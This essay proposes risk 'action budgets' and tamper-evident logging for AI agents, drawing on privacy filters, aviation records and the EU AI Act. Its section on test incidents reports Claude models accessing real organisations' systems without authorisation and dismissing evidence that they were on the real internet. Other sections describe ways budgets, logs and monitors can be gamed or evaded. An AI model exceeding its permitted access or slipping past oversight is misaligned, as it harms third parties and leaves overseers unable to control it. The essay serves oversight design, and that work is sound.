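In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when an analyst chooses each question, and its ε, after seeing earlier answers. They defined a privacy filter, which takes the ε values so far and outputs "continue" or "halt", so that the analysis stops before it exceeds a preset budget. They also defined a privacy odometer, which tracks the privacy loss without a preset limit.

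Adding up the privacy losses from 10,000 questions at ε = 0.001 each gives a total of 10. A tighter formula, whose total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, gives about 1.05 with a one-in-a-million allowance for failure. Rogers and colleagues proved that one cannot simply apply this formula when the losses are chosen along the way. The simple sum remains valid in that case, and they constructed a separate filter that keeps most of the tighter formula's improvement.

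An action budget resembles the simple sum, because an AI system also chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones, but we can't expect a similar saving. For 10,000 independent actions, each with exactly a 10⁻⁷ chance of causing harm, the true chance of any harm is 0.0009995, only slightly below the union bound of 0.001.

The amount to deduct for each action is also less certain in an AI system's risk budget than in a privacy budget. A privacy engineer chooses how much noise to add and can calculate ε from it, while a gatekeeper with incomplete knowledge has to estimate the chance that an action will cause harm. Privacy filters therefore show that this kind of accounting can work, but not that an AI system's risk estimates are accurate.

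They do suggest where to keep the account. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a system for measuring online advertising, sets a privacy budget for each user's device and blocks any query that would exceed it. The budget is attached to the data being protected, so an advertiser can't reset it by changing its software.

### What should carry the count

A disk wears out, so its count describes the condition of the metal. An AI model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, don't wear out when the model acts. An action budget instead records how much risk somebody has imposed on other people. The count therefore doesn't have to follow the model, and there are several things it could follow:

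| The count follows | What it adds together | How someone could get a fresh budget |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every copy of one trained model | Retrain the model slightly |
| The version | Everything released under one version name | Rename the model or release an update |
| The copy | One deployment | Start another deployment |
| The operator | Everything one company runs, with any model | Move the work to a subsidiary |
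| The task | Everything done for one job | Divide the job or describe it as a new one |

Giving each copy its own risk budget is the weakest choice. If 50 deployments each receive a budget of 0.001, their combined risk may reach 0.05. That might be acceptable if each deployment could harm only its own customers and 0.001 was the limit for each group of customers, but it is 50 times too much if the limit was meant to protect the public from one disaster that any of the deployments could cause.

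*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes an account that might cover one legal entity, one category of action, one currency and a rolling period of time. Within an account, splitting an action into smaller ones does not reduce the total charge, which depends only on the exposure at the beginning and the end. Opening a new session, relabelling an action or sending it through another AI system must not reset the account. Chen warns that simple designs fail to ensure this.

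A rolling period is practical because a company may want to run AI systems indefinitely. But unlike a disk's life limit, which never renews, a rolling budget limits only the rate of risk. A limit of 0.001 a month, for example, allows up to 0.12 over ten years.

The follow-up paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), assumes that the operator wants to pay as little as possible. Suppose the charge on each account is the square of its total exposure. Ten units in one account cost 100, but a company that spreads them over ten subsidiaries pays only 10 × 1² = 10. Chen proposes adding up all exposure under common control before calculating the charge, which brings it back to 100. This works only if somebody can find out who controls the subsidiaries.

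The operator seems best placed to keep the main account, because it decides what the AI system may touch and can switch it off. But operators can't see one another's accounts. If 50 companies use a model with the same hidden defect, each may stay within its budget while the total risk from the defect keeps growing. The developer would need to keep a second account covering all of them, which is feasible when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can make everyone who runs a copy report its use.

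With two accounts, the gatekeeper may deduct from the operator's account and then find the developer's account empty, so the operator loses budget for an action that never ran. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for privacy budgets on the web, avoids similar waste on queries with an all-or-nothing filter. An action gatekeeper could do the same by checking both balances before deducting from either.

### Retraining, copying and renaming

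Retraining should change the risk counted for each future action, but not the risk already counted. Suppose a model has taken 6,000 actions, each with a risk bound of 10⁻⁷, using 0.0006 of a 0.001 budget. The developer retrains it, and the gatekeeper can now justify a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per action. The remaining 0.0004 allows 8,000 more actions. Resetting the budget would allow 20,000 more and bring the total risk to 0.0016.

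Airlines do the same when they move a disk to an engine with a lower thrust rating. Retraining can also make a model more dangerous, so the gatekeeper should not rely on bounds that depend on the old version's behavior until someone has tested the new one.

If a copied deployment keeps its unused allowance, the same allowance can be used twice. An operator might save a snapshot of a deployment with 250 actions left, let the deployment use them, and then restore the snapshot after a fault. The restored deployment would again show 250 actions left. Two copies started from one snapshot could also each use the same 250. To prevent this, the ledger can tie each reservation to one running process and require every restored or copied deployment to request a new reservation.

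Renaming is easier to detect because the developer can calculate a hash of the model's weights. If two names have the same hash, they refer to the same model. Retraining changes the hash, so a registry also has to record which model each retrained one came from. An operator could still register one model and run another. Chen proposes penalties that leave an insured operator no better off for misreporting its model. Enforcing them requires a way to detect false reports, and a hash taken on the machine that runs the model would be more direct evidence of which model is in use.

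If the operator keeps the main count, most of these resets have no effect, because a new model starts with the old balance. The operator still needs to know which model took each action, in case a defect turns up later and the operator has to recalculate how much of the budget those actions used.

### Tests that reached real systems

A gatekeeper can count every action and still deduct too little from the budget. The AI company Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A fuller assessment from Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

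In each test, a model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

Anthropic has not described an action budget for these tests, but one would have deducted too little for internet actions labelled as simulation. Suppose a gatekeeper deducts 10⁻⁹ for an action in a sealed simulation and 10⁻⁵ for the same action on the internet. If 1,000 internet actions were labelled "simulation", it would deduct a total of 0.000001. The correct deduction would be 0.01, ten times the entire budget of 0.001. Some Rolls-Royce engines had the same problem when they flew a more severe profile than the one their life limits were based on.

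The union bound allows for related harms, but it assumes that every pᵢ is high enough. It offers no protection here because one configuration error made the charge too low for every outside action in a run.

The models' own statements would not have been a safe basis for the charge. In July Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation as too strong and found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet.

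Anthropic examined three models closely, and they behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Making the evidence against this clearer did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stood down.

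Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A gatekeeper that took its rate from the same reasoning would have made the same mistake.

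It would be safer to charge the internet rate unless an independent check shows that the network is closed, much as the FAA assumes the worst about powder-metal parts of unknown date. Some harmless tests would then use more of the budget, but a tester could avoid this by checking the connection before starting.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. The environment label would have been right in that case, but the rate would also have had to reflect what the model might do with the access.

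Deductions from the budget can be corrected afterwards only if someone finds the runs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set containing the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million found all four and nothing else as serious.

Even a complete correction helps less with an AI system than with a disk. A disk accumulates damage, so an airline that finds an undercount in time can remove the disk before it bursts. A correction can't undo the risk that an AI system's past actions have already posed. Raising the amount counted against the budget can only reduce the number of future actions.

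## Records that could support an AI action budget

A gatekeeper can charge the right amount for every action it sees and still let an AI system exceed its budget, if the record of those actions is incomplete or false. Engine records have gone wrong in five ways that an AI system's logs could repeat:

| Failure | In engine records | What exists for AI actions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | Nobody logs a ferry flight | Receipts from the tools the system used |
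| Altered entry | Eugene Shanks falsified part records | Append-only logs |
| Entry attached to the wrong thing | GE listed two disks as MPO 00385 | Identifiers for each running copy |
| Record lost too early | Nobody could find ALCOA's 1971 test results | Legal minimum retention periods |
| Records never compared | AOG's customers filed reused certificates separately | Matching logs that different companies keep |

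### How an append-only log works

An append-only log accepts new entries but exposes any later change to old ones. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. If an authority issues the certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs where anyone can look for wrongly issued certificates. The same method could log any kind of data, and *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies it to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

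Suppose a log holds seven actions, numbered 0 to 6. The log's software builds a tree of hashes:

1. It hashes each action separately, which gives H0 to H6.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. H0 and H1 give H01, H2 and H3 give H23, and H4 and H5 give H45. H6 has no partner, so it moves up unchanged.
3. It does the same again. H01 and H23 give H0123, while H45 and H6 give H456.
4. It hashes H0123 and H456 together to get a single hash, the root, which the log signs and publishes.

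If somebody changes one character of action 3, then H3, H23, H0123 and the root all change.

The inclusion proof for action 3 consists of the hashes H2, H01 and H456, which the log supplies. A checker hashes action 3 to get H3, combines it with H2 to get H23, combines that with H01, and then combines the result with H456. If the final hash equals the signed root, the log contains the action.

A consistency proof shows that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H0123, when the log held four actions. The log now supplies H456, and the auditor combines it with H0123. If somebody has deleted action 2 in the meantime, the result won't match the current root.

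These proofs stay short as the log grows. For a log of 10,000 actions, an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. *Right to History* cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

The auditor needs its own saved root because an operator that holds the only copy could delete an action, rebuild the whole tree and publish a new root with valid proofs. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to the auditor and another to everyone else, which is why Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Some newer designs have independent witnesses sign each root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trails on a blockchain, which gives outsiders something to compare them with.

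Neither proof reveals an unlogged action. If a system takes 10,000 actions but its software logs only 9,800, the tree has 9,800 entries and every check still passes.

In Certificate Transparency, the log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. Browsers can reject certificates that lack one, which makes unlogged certificates nearly useless. Tools could likewise refuse any request from an AI system that comes without a signed timestamp for that action. This seems the most promising idea to borrow because it makes logging a condition of acting, though it works only at tools that enforce the rule.

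### Telling deployments apart

Each entry has to identify which agent took the action. A hash of the model's weights is not enough, because 40 deployments of one model share it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such a hash a partial identifier, since it only groups agents by release. The paper adds a second identifier for each agent. Software generates it cryptographically, so it is unique without a central issuer.

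*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for instances, such as one chat session with the model Claude 3. It compares this to identifying one Boeing 747, which also lets people look up information about other 747s. An action budget needs to identify both the instance and the model, because the instance identifier lets an operator add up one deployment's actions and the model hash helps find every deployment with the same defect. Airlines use a disk's serial number and heat number in much the same way.

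Agents can also start other agents. Suppose an agent with an allowance of 250 actions creates five helpers, each with its own account at a different service. Software often accesses an account with an OAuth token, a kind of digital permit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a token can't link one agent's activity at different services, or link helpers to the agent that created them. Without that link, the gatekeeper might give each helper a fresh allowance. An identifier that names the parent agent would solve this, but a thief can steal an identifier and use up somebody else's budget.

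Standards work is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations can make agents log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. They were considering existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM could create, update and withdraw agents' identities. The comment period closed on 2 April 2026.

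Their project would start with agents inside a company and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible start and would suit one operator with 40 deployments, but it would do less for a budget that covers 50 companies. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

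### Receipts from the tools

Most logs of agents' actions come from the agent's own software or from programs its operator runs. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that a faulty or compromised agent can omit or invent entries, and that a dishonest operator can rewrite them. A signed receipt for each tool call would help, but how much depends on who signs it.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime, which is the software that carries out a model's tool calls, signs the receipts. Each receipt includes the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the request and the result. The model never has the signing key, so it can't fake a receipt for a search that never happened. But the operator usually controls the runtime and can use it to sign false receipts.

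*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) puts the agent in a wrapper that signs a receipt for every external call. Other software then compares the receipts with the agent's own explanation. The agent could still do things undetected, despite the paper's claim that it can't, because it may find a route around the wrapper, and one call can contain many actions. If the agent runs a script that deletes 1,000 records, the wrapper may sign only one receipt, for the script.

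Figuera's design, called Sello, has the tool sign:

1. The agent calls a service and presents a token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token, then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the result.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public append-only log.
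5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

An operator with full control of the agent still can't forge a receipt without a service's key. But the agent may act somewhere that issues no receipts, or a service may help the operator by signing false ones. The log can also withhold entries. If it returns only 10 of 20 receipts, those 10 still pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: logs that sign a statement that their answer is complete, owners who download the entire log, and services that send each receipt to several logs.

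Sello's rule for handling replayed receipts would be wrong for an action budget because it can merge separate actions. A service could replay an old receipt, so the owner treats receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action type, request, result and time to the nearest second. Suppose an agent sends the same €50 refund 20 times in the same second, and the service answers each request with an identical "success". The owner would count one refund. A budget should count all 20, even if this means sometimes counting a replayed receipt twice, because wasting some allowance is better than understating the risk from real actions.

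Figuera compares Sello with seven other schemes and credits none of the seven with receipts signed by the receiving service. This seems unfair to one of them, Signet, because Figuera describes Signet's tool servers as signing responses with their own keys. No service had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote, and services have little reason to adopt it on their own.

### Comparing the records

Reconciliation means comparing records that different parties made of the same actions. Each party sees something different:

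| Record | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | Actions the operator's software noticed | Anything that bypassed that software |
| Model provider's log | Tool calls the model requested | Whether the software carried them out |
| Tool's log | Requests that arrived, and their results | Actions through other tools |
| Billing system | How much use somebody paid for | Free actions, and what each action did |

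Billing records are less detailed than the others, but the seller wants to charge for everything and the customer wants to avoid overpaying, so one of them has a reason to object to a mistake in either direction.

Suppose a budget allows 10,000 actions at a risk of 10⁻⁷ each, and the operator's log shows 10,000. If 2% of actions go unlogged, the true number is 10,000 / 0.98 ≈ 10,204, and the total risk is about 0.00102 instead of 0.001. An operator that knew this could stay within the budget by stopping at 9,800 recorded actions.

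The operator can estimate the gap from the tools' receipts. Suppose the tools issued 9,900 receipts, of which 9,702 match entries in the operator's log of 10,000 actions. The log then contains 9,702 / 9,900 = 98% of the actions with receipts. If it also contains 98% of the actions without receipts, the true total is again 10,204. Together, the log and receipts cover 10,000 + 9,900 − 9,702 = 10,198 different actions, so about six appear in neither.

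Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that an action missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. If an agent reaches an outside server by an unapproved route, that action may be missing from both records, and the estimate will then be too low.

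The missing actions may also be unusually dangerous. If the 204 unlogged actions carry a risk of 10⁻⁵ each, they add 0.00204 to the total risk, twice the budget. A 2% gap might therefore be tolerable for small refunds but not for deleting backups. For dangerous tools, the operator should investigate every mismatch.

Both records need a common number for each action so that the operator can match them. The gatekeeper could number each action it approves, and the tool could copy that number into its receipt. If the receipts include numbers 4,316 and 4,318 but not 4,317, somebody can ask what happened to the missing action. Without these numbers, the operator can compare only totals, and 50 missing entries could cancel out 50 duplicates.

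The comparison also has to be quick, because 40 busy deployments could use up this budget within hours, long before a monthly invoice arrived.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties for high-risk AI systems in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use.

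The Act does not require an entry for every action or a running total of risk, so an operator could comply without being able to tell how much of an action budget its system had used. Many AI agents, such as one that manages an ordinary company's databases, may not count as high-risk.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act sets the log retention period for providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and Article 26 sets it for deployers, the organisations that use them. Both must keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* specifically mentions data protection law as a possible reason for a different period.

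An amendment of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private operator could therefore run an unchanged older system for years without any duty under the Act to keep its logs.

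### A two-year budget with six months of logs

The minimum period would not support a budget that runs for years. Suppose a system takes 250 actions a month for two years. The gatekeeper charges 10⁻⁷ for each, so the 6,000 actions use 0.0006 of a 0.001 budget. Engineers then discover that deletions carry a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷. One action in ten was a deletion, but the operator has kept only the last six months of logs and a total for the rest:

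| Period | Actions | What the operator knows | Corrected charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months | 1,500 | 150 were deletions | 0.00021 |
| Earlier 18 months | 4,500 | Only the total | At most 0.00225 |
| Whole period | 6,000 | At least 150 were deletions | At most 0.00246 |

The operator has to assume that all 4,500 earlier actions were deletions, so it must treat the budget as exceeded and stop the system. With complete logs, the corrected charge would be 0.00084 and the system could continue.

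A budget's logs should therefore last at least as long as the budget, plus enough time for someone to find a mistake. In aviation, the correction for oscillating autothrottles reached back almost five years. An operator could argue that "appropriate to the intended purpose" already means years for a system with a long budget, but a cautious designer would specify the period.

CEN, the European standards body, put a draft standard out for comment in May 2026 that is more demanding than the six-month minimum. Under the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, if a possible harm is irreversible, logs must be kept until people can identify and attribute the harm. That is a better principle, although nobody can know in advance how long the logs will need to be kept. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither this draft nor the related international logging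 standard was final.

The AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation available for ten years, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Member states must also set rules for preserving this documentation if the provider goes bankrupt, but Article 19 has no such provision for logs. Investigators might therefore be able to learn how a system worked nine years ago but have no record of what it did.

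### Objections to a shared record

A complete record of what AI agents do would also reveal much about the people they act for, such as their purchases, medical appointments and messages. Hashing details such as phone numbers protects them less than it appears to, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Sello encrypts the details, but the log still shows which service signed each receipt and which token the agent used. An observer could see that 12 receipts from a cancer clinic involved the same token, even without being able to read them.

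Encryption also makes a budget hard to check. Only the owner can read a Sello receipt, and the owner may want the total to look low. If the owner loses the key, nobody can read the receipts. Each service would have to encrypt a second copy for an auditor or leave the type of action and its charge unencrypted.

An append-only log also conflicts with people's right to have personal data erased. The operator can keep names and messages in an ordinary database and put only an encrypted reference in the log. When somebody asks for erasure, the operator deletes the data and the key but keeps the log entry and the amount deducted from the action budget. This preserves the count, though a court might decide that the remaining entry is personal data.

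Companies have similar worries about trade secrets, because a competitor could work out how the business was doing from the number of refunds or orders an agent processed each day. This is a good reason not to publish the entries, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor. The AI Act already requires authorities that obtain a provider's logs to keep them confidential.

Receipts require little computing power or storage. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, on a laptop and without network delays. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes. At 40,000 actions a day, creating the receipts would take 18 seconds of processor time daily, and a year's receipts would fill about 7 gigabytes. The larger expense would be changing every tool and paying staff to investigate mismatches. Large customers or insurers could encourage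 these changes by refusing to use tools that don't issue receipts, much as browsers gave website owners a reason to want logged certificates.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to deal with because nobody can make every user report. But an agent still needs a bank or a cloud company to move money or rent servers, and that company could demand an identifier and a signed timestamp whichever model the agent uses. This would bring many ordinary users into the record. It would not catch somebody who uses services without such checks or breaks into a system, so a shared budget can't cap the total risk from every copy of an open-weight model.

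It is also unclear who should hold the record. Operators have a reason to leave things out, developers could learn about their customers' business if they held it, and a government database of everything AI agents do would invite surveillance. It seems best to divide the record, with operators keeping the details, tools keeping receipts, and an independent auditor keeping the log's roots and the running total. The auditor could ask for the entries behind any total, and if the operator had changed them, they would no longer match an earlier root.

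Certificate Transparency relies partly on website owners, who watch the logs for certificates in their names. Nobody has the same interest in checking a stranger's risk total, so somebody would have to pay the auditor. Once the postponed duties apply, EU authorities will be able to request a provider's logs, but only those the provider controls. If a defective model ran at 50 companies, an authority would have to collect the other logs from those companies and add up the actions itself.
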